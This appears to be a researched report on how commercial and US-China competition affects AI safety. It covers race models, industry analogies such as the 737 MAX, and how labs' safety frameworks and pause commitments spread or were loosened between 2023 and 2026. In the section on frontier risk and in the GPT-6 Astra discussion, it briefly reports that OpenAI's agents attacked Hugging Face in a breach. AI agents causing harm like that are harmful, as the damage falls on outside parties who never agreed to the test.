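A rival that skips costly work saves time, almost by definition. The other steps in the argument are empirical claims, and any of them could be false. Safety work may improve a product enough to pay for itself. Customers may avoid a company whose model has caused an accident. A company with other income, such as Google, can fall behind its rivals for years without shrinking. Cautious staff may stay and argue for caution, or gather at one company and give it an advantage in hiring.

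Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, examine the costs of safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company pays for testing and research, and loses the sales of any product it refuses to build. They expect these costs to matter most when being first is valuable, but say it may not be. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and they often do better.

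The evidence on investors is limited. Martin notes that AI shares fell within days of the September calls for slower development. Investors therefore seem to regard restraint as expensive, but a fall across the sector does not show that they would move their money from a careful company to a careless one.

There is also some experimental evidence that falling behind pushes people towards unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum private risk. They had no board, lawyers or reputation to consider, so the result supports the argument's claims about how people react to falling behind more than its predictions about companies.

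### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known mathematical version of the argument that competition can weaken safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner avoids disaster with probability s.

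A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let d be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going just below s − d. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − d, which is therefore what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good for the runner-up when

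s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. It therefore chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams with full information.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The runner-up could overtake by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, but that would be worth about 0.2 to it, the same as staying behind (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety level halves to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader cares as much about disaster as before, but being more careful would now give the runner-up a reason to overtake.

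Both teams would prefer that they both choose complete safety, because the leader would get 1 instead of 0.4 and the runner-up 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if only the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and that win would be worth more to it than the 0.5 it would get by staying behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also let capability vary at random between 0 and a maximum, and asked how the danger depends on the number of teams and on what they know. If the maximum is 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

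| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. Knowing rivals' capabilities also adds danger, since a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Both effects can reverse. When teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. When enmity between teams is low and capability counts for little, teams that know every team's capability can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

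AI developers are closest to the case of full information, because companies publish test scores and outsiders can measure any released AI system. In the model, the harmful knowledge is about rivals' capabilities. The model gives no reason to avoid a different kind of openness, telling rivals how carefully a company tests its systems.

### What the model leaves out

The model has one race, one prize and one disaster that is equally bad for everyone. It has no customers, courts or regulators, and every precaution slows whoever takes it. The same method can show the effect of relaxing these assumptions, starting from the example in which the leader chose 0.4.

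Some safety work also improves the product, since customers will pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably. If half of a team's safety effort has this effect, the runner-up must give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. This applies only to precautions that benefit customers. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, does little for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

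Now suppose safety work brings no such benefit, but a company that causes a disaster pays a penalty worth half as much as winning, through lawsuits or lost customers. The leader can again choose a safety level of 0.8. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go below 0.6 and accept a 40% chance of paying the penalty, so overtaking would be worth no more than staying behind. Later race models include similar effects. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety procedures risks a setback that hurts only itself, and the risk grows with each violation.

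*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which a developer that cuts corners may be caught and lose that round's earnings to a careful rival. Suppose each round is worth 4, careful work costs 1, and an unsafe developer works three times as fast. Two careful developers earn 1 each. Against a careful rival, an unsafe developer earns 3 if it isn't caught and nothing if it is. Cutting corners therefore earns less per round, on average, than careful work once the chance of being caught exceeds two-thirds, though a large enough final prize could still make it worthwhile.

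Askell and colleagues think AI developers have market and legal incentives to make their products safe, but weaker ones than companies in most industries. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, just as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so one worth $1 trillion has little more financial reason to prevent a disaster costing $5 trillion than one costing $1 trillion.

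Regulation works differently because it limits what the runner-up can do. If a regulator forbids any safety level below 0.7, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 can use all of it for extra safety, choosing 0.9, and still win, because the runner-up cannot legally go low enough to overtake. But a minimum of 0.1 would change nothing in this example, because the leader was already above it and the runner-up could still undercut anything higher than 0.4. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that these companies do not race to the bottom, because regulation, liability and customers have together raised the minimum to a level that most people accept.

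Badly designed rules may do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that punishing unsafe developers can also slow innovation too much, and that rewarding careful ones sometimes avoids this.

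The last way to reduce the pressure on safety is to make losing the race less painful. If enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader can again choose a safety level of 0.8. A windfall clause, a promise to share extreme profits, might have this effect, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to the race model. Google's shareholding in Anthropic should also help, because Google earns something when its rival succeeds.

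Askell and colleagues treat careful development as a problem of cooperation, in which each company would be careful if it expected the others to be. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- A company that cheats does not gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

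Embedded evaluators could help companies trust each other, since they would be a neutral source on whether a rival was keeping its word. The gains from cheating are harder to reduce in a market where a few months' lead can win large customers. American competition law also makes companies wary of agreeing to slow down together. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei's September plan includes an antitrust waiver for this reason.

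### How much of the danger comes from the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed, numerical model of the race. In it, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. A company that reaches the second point sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys everything for all three.

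In the model, companies that race put half of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. A racing company accepts another month's delay only if it removes 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires. Most of this difference comes from the prize for winning, and the rest arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds.

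These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until the simulated companies chose to spend half their computing power on research, so the model cannot show that real companies race this fast. The share of the extra risk due to the prize ranges from 39% to 91%, depending on whether one removes the prize or the shared danger first.

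Other results depend less on the exact numbers. One company slowing down alone benefits the industry much less than a common rule would. More safety work helps less than one might expect because companies respond by racing harder. When Gan has every company use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only from 75% to about 54%. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed under its audits.

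Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. This is not a strong defence of today's open-weight releases, because developers publish weights after the work is finished, keep some of their research private, and give foreign rivals the results too.

Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach, but their model does not include these effects. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies find it harder to sustain a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. The models differ because an agreement to slow down requires a way to detect cheating, while a single unregulated race has no agreement to enforce.

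### Rivalry between the United States and China

Competition between companies and competition between countries have different remedies. Congress could impose one safety standard on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of them would lose business to the others by meeting it. But Congress cannot impose that standard on DeepSeek, except as a condition of selling in the United States. Governments also worry about national security, not just income, so they may accept risks that no company would take for profit.

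American officials often cite China's progress as a reason not to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. Trump answered the September calls for restraint by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

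*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead allows, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on chips and on copying American models, to keep the lead as large as possible while development slows. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company may be right about the danger, but these controls would also weaken some of its cheapest competitors.

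Most current estimates put Chinese models six to nine months behind US models. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI, but would add two more because Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models private for longer. CAISI found a similar lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as export controls and measures against copying take effect.

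*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a very different impression. It reports a performance gap of about 3%, the smallest on record. But a small difference in scores can represent months of work. If the best model scores 150 on an index and the best score rises by 15 points a year, a model that trails by 3% is between three and four months behind.

The gap would probably be larger if Chinese developers had no American models to learn from. American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. There is little evidence for this estimate, and ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers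 also benefit from published research, cheaper second-hand training data and probably theft.

This dependence weakens the argument that safety rules would make the United States lose the AI race. If American companies held every new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six more months for models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay about the same or even widen. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by only 1% or 2%. Both writers are sympathetic to stronger safety measures, but neither estimate depends on China slowing down voluntarily.

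A larger lead may not make American officials feel safer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. People also worry about China's engineers, electricity and data, which Qian thinks have little effect on who has the best model. For example, of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

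In the race model, only the nearest rival puts pressure on the leader to reduce safety. If Anthropic and OpenAI are within weeks of each other, each has more reason to hurry because of the other than because of a Chinese developer seven months behind. A government may still worry about China, but that worry poorly explains why two American companies would cut corners on safety to compete with each other.

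*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adapts the race model to two states. Each can pause, which is completely safe in the model, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think that losing control would be far worse than losing the race, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear losing control less and are nearly level, both race. In intermediate cases, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing.

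Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their result does not favour a pause in every case. Talk of total victory makes a pause less likely because it raises the apparent value of winning. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei assumes the case in which the trailing state never stops. It says greater fear of catastrophe would change that state's choice, but a shortage of chips would not. The claim about chips is too strong, because computing power is part of the model's capability gap, and a large enough gap leaves the trailing state less hope of overtaking.

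### The Race to the Top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he thinks a company can also use competition to spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes this as setting an example of responsible development and using market-like forces to make others follow.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He has sometimes seen similar effects among customers and in the media. Other companies can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed risk analyses can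 help the public supervise the industry.

If this is right, the erosion argument is wrong about customers and hiring, since customers and recruits can both reward care. Good AI researchers are scarce enough for their preferences to matter, and OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is the kind of imitation the theory predicts. But the evidence about recruits is Amodei's account of his own company's influence. Rivals are also likely to copy the practices that candidates can see. Publishing a policy is easier than delaying a model, and a candidate cannot easily tell whether the policy has ever stopped anything. thezvi adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

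A more serious objection is that the strategy speeds up AI development across the field. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead has this effect, though it also lets a company do more to raise the others' safety standards. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi thinks Anthropic's safety standard is far too low to justify the extra speed, and points out that Amodei himself thinks a company can influence the others without being in front.

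The race model partly supports each side. A careful company that is far ahead can put a great deal of effort into safety without losing its lead, and Anthropic's case for leading depends on this. But founding another company adds a team to the race, and a strong new rival usually shrinks the leader's lead. Which effect has been larger depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

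Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting companies settle the matter at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it warns about, and he doubts that an industry should regulate itself. Amodei also says nobody should rely entirely on self-regulation by large technology companies, so the two disagree more about how far to trust Anthropic in the meantime.

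### Airlines, emissions tests and the 737 MAX

Other industries have longer records than AI. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She found that airlines with lower profit margins later had more accidents and minor incidents, and that the correlation was stronger among the smaller carriers. This does not prove that financial pressure caused the accidents, since a badly run airline may both lose money and have more accidents. But it is what one would expect if companies short of money spend less on maintenance and training.

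If AI developers behave similarly, the poorer ones deserve the most attention. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Rich companies deserve attention too, because a developer can take in a lot of money and still be under pressure from investors to grow fast.

The rate of fatal airline accidents continued to fall in the decades after 1978, when Congress passed a law to end federal control of air fares and routes. New airlines entered the market and several well-known ones eventually went bankrupt, so Rose's result might have led one to expect more fatal accidents. From February 2009 to January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person.

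The record shows that airline safety can improve under fierce competition, but it does not prove that price competition was harmless, because better aircraft and navigation account for much of the improvement. The 1978 law opened up prices and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety, so no airline could legally save money by ignoring its rules. Airliner crashes are also impossible to hide, and investigators publish the causes. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, Congress tightened requirements for pilots at every airline.

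Evidence from vehicle inspection is less reassuring. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, though the pollution harmed everyone else. Because the state capped prices, stations competed on leniency instead.

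The study is most relevant to outside evaluators of AI. If companies can choose among several auditors, as the White House Accord allows, an auditor that fails a model may lose the next contract to one that would have passed it. Adding evaluators could therefore make evaluation less strict. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself or paying them from a common fund.

Competition can damage safety even in an industry with a regulator and only two main rivals, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX. Airbus launched the more fuel-efficient A320neo in December 2010. Boeing responded in August 2011 by launching a version of its 737 with new engines, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Airlines did not want to pay for more pilot training,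 and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator sessions. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee's majority staff, in their final report of September 2020, blamed the 737 MAX crashes on, among other causes, the financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus and an FAA that had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's employees. Boeing lost more than $20 billion as regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. But those losses came after the deaths, and the prospect of them had not been enough to make Boeing's managers more careful.

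In these cases, competition did the most harm when customers could not see a danger or were not exposed to it, and when the people checking safety depended on the companies they checked. It did less harm when accidents were public and an independent authority enforced the same minimum standard for everyone. Aviation had both a good safety record after 1978 and the 737 MAX crashes, so having a regulator matters less than whether the regulator does its own checking.

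Competition will therefore probably affect some kinds of AI safety much more than others. A business will soon notice if a model deletes its files or leaks its data, and can switch suppliers, so developers have good commercial reasons to prevent that. Frontier risk is more like vehicle pollution, because the harm can fall on people who didn't buy the product. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they damaged a company that had not asked for the test. The victims of a biological attack would not be the customers who had paid for the model. Neither the United States nor China has an authority that must check every frontier model for such dangers before its release.

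## Which company commitments spread, weakened or disappeared

Between 2023 and 2026, the leading American developers published more about safety than before, but most loosened or dropped their promises to hold back a dangerous model. This roughly fits the pattern expected if competition weakens safety, with companies keeping the easy promises and dropping those that could delay a model. Competition was not the only cause, and it explains some of these retreats much better than others.

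### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI.

| Developer | First framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 (beta version) |
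| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) |

Imitation is the best explanation for OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* appeared three months after Anthropic's policy and credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies. The next version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), acknowledges that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chose which risks to track.

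Anthropic (2026) also claims some credit for Google DeepMind's framework, which it says followed "within a few months". Google DeepMind actually published it eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul commitments, so the summit probably influenced at least the timing. Meta and xAI published their frameworks more than 16 months after Anthropic's, just before the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. This suggests that a public promise with a deadline influenced them more than Anthropic's example did.

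Companies wrote the first frameworks before any law required them, but the law now makes them harder to abandon. California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for large developers to have one. OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets these requirements, and Anthropic has a similar document. Legislators borrowed the idea from the companies. One company started the practice voluntarily in 2023, and by 2026 it had become a legal duty in California. This is the best evidence in the record for Amodei's "Race to the Top".

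### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's commitment to pause, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

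Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes a promise to keep at least ASL-3 protections, such as filters and access controls, on models past its chemical and biological thresholds. Version 3.0 only recommends protecting model weights against theft by foreign states, which the old policy would have required for more capable models. Version 3.1 added in April that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Any company has that freedom, so the addition does not restore the promise that version 3.0 removed.

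The old promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception beyond emergencies, so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

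Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 reverses the default. If a new model called for expensive security that no rival had, the old policy required Anthropic to install it or publicly invoke the exception. The new policy lets Anthropic keep its current security until rivals improve theirs or Anthropic has a clear lead. If every company waits for the others, none will install the security, and none will have to announce that it has lowered its standards.

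Anthropic gives three reasons for the change:

- It found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
- Governments have acted slowly, and the political climate has moved towards competitiveness and growth.
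- One company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quotes, Anthropic was blunter and cited "heightened competition" along with the lack of effective regulation.

The thresholds are ambiguous, and METR and Anthropic later disagreed about whether the company's models had reached one of them. But Anthropic could have responded to ambiguity by defining the thresholds better or by being cautious, as it was in May 2025 when it activated ASL-3 protections without being sure that its new model needed them. Uncertainty alone therefore does not explain why it stopped promising to pause. Fear of falling behind explains the change, and Anthropic says so itself, though it describes the danger as losing its ability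 to do safety research and influence others, rather than losing sales. These dangers are hard to separate, since the company can afford frontier research only if it keeps selling frontier models.

The timing also suggests that the old policy was about to become harder to comply with. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with one for models that compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

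Version 3.0 was the largest of several changes. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of abandoning a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic now admits that it left the higher levels largely undefined. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first ASL-3 model, it also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but a more natural reading is that it could not meet the original standard in time.

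Some revisions strengthened commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, the power to request outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version added a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective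 than the other developer's.

These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's exception of October 2024, and outsiders would at least learn from the announcement that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. The clause is a direct response to competition, since it applies only when a rival acts.

OpenAI made a second change that had less to do with rivals. It had required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, but Fortune (2025) reports that it made them voluntary. The new framework tracks only risks that meet five conditions, including that the harm be immediate or irreparable. Slow damage to public debate does not easily meet that condition.

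OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework kept a pause commitment for the most dangerous models. OpenAI was to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified good enough safeguards for that level. A contemporary review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards were, and said that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

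GPT-6 Astra tested this rule in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and described the stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI took the threshold into account, but it decided what would satisfy the rule when it already had a valuable model waiting, which setting rules in advance is supposed to prevent.

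In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said only that it might pause deployment or development if a model reached a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. It published a second version on 4 February 2025, adding that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's precautions do little good if the rest of the field does not take them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments. The commitments did weaken, but the first version had never firmly promised a pause.

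Meta's first framework had stricter wording. It committed Meta to stop developing a model that reached the critical level if Meta could not reduce the risk. But a model counted as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not count if a rival's model already posed the same danger. This condition works much like a competitor clause, and it suited Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had since weakened its commitment to pause, narrowed the risks its framework covers and not disclosed its thresholds. Meta also began to keep its flagship models closed in this period, which reduces some of the risk.

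Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the index's panel described the changes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts". One reviewer blamed Anthropic in particular for undermining frameworks "across the board". The order of events does not support that much blame, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted competitor clauses about a year before Anthropic dropped its commitment, although Anthropic's 2024 exception came before both clauses.

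The reviewers' objection to the clauses themselves is stronger. If each company may relax its rules when another does, one careless developer can loosen the rules for all of them. Suppose xAI releases a model with poor safeguards against hacking. OpenAI may then lower its requirements to just above xAI's, and Google DeepMind may cite both companies to justify lowering its own. Each company would have followed its own framework, yet all the safeguards would be weaker than before.

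### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, or about 5% a year. Because the company was expanding fast, the promised amount would be a smaller part of its resources each year.

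OpenAI reportedly did not keep even this promise. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received its share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

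This retreat shows market pressure more directly than any other, because the research competed with products for scarce chips. Office politics may also have contributed, since Sutskever had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and Altman returned within days. But the company never claimed that the research had become unnecessary or that the promise had been too vague to keep.

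OpenAI now spends heavily on a different kind of safety work, monitoring the models it already has. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2026, which it needs in order to keep using those models, adds about 20% in computing overhead. The superalignment team was meant to prepare for models that did not yet exist, so its work was easier to postpone.

### Late reports and shorter tests

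At the White House in 2023, companies promised to publish reports on their new models' capabilities and limitations. In 2025, several of these reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and published no system card, because it did not consider the model a frontier model. xAI, which had not made the White House promise, released Grok 4 in July and published its safety report in August.

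A report takes little work to write once the tests are complete, so a late one suggests that the company would not hold up a launch to finish it. The companies could defend each delay by pointing to loose definitions of "release" or "frontier", but SB 53 has since removed much of this discretion. Large developers must now publish a report no later than the day they release a new frontier model in California.

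Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had only days to examine its latest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed pressure to release quickly and keep ahead of rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The article did not name these people. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. It gave the same reason in the framework it published a few days later, arguing that frequent releases require tests that can run at scale.

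Automation can make up for some of the lost time. A program can ask a model thousands of known dangerous questions overnight, but people still need time to think of new attacks. In its defence, OpenAI partly concedes the point, since it needed faster tests to keep up with faster releases.

### Military work

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. Anthropic made exceptions to its usage policy for some government agencies in mid-2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors that November. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies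 should lead.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for companies planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so direct revenue is a poor explanation for why companies relaxed their bans on military use. Fear of China, a wish to please the government and a real change of mind about defence explain more. The companies also changed their policies at about the same time, which made the change less embarrassing for each of them.

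These bans covered who may use a model and for what, so dropping them is not evidence that the companies care less about frontier risk. Some limits also remain, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

### Compliance with the White House and Seoul promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. They split each commitment into specific actions and gave credit for those they could confirm from public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

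A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero, so the study partly measures how much companies disclose. The study also leaves out promises a company made on its own. OpenAI could therefore come first in the year after it reportedly failed to deliver the computing power it had promised its safety team.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments was uneven too. In December 2025, SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 companies, including ten of the 16 first signatories. The other six, including IBM, Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu, were ten months past the deadline for publishing theirs. The rated frameworks scored poorly, though SaferAI's criteria go well beyond what the companies had promised.

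Competitor clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pause commitment, which has no exception for what rivals do. The Seoul text lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic explained its revision publicly and at length, so it followed this procedure more closely than it followed the pause commitment itself.

### The companies' defence

Anthropic's main defence is that the old promise had become unrealistic and it was better to say so. Williams and Freund reach much the same conclusion after considering the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. Using the exception in the promise instead would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Under the old policy, the company already had an incentive to decide that a model had not reached a threshold, because deciding otherwise could have stopped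 its business.

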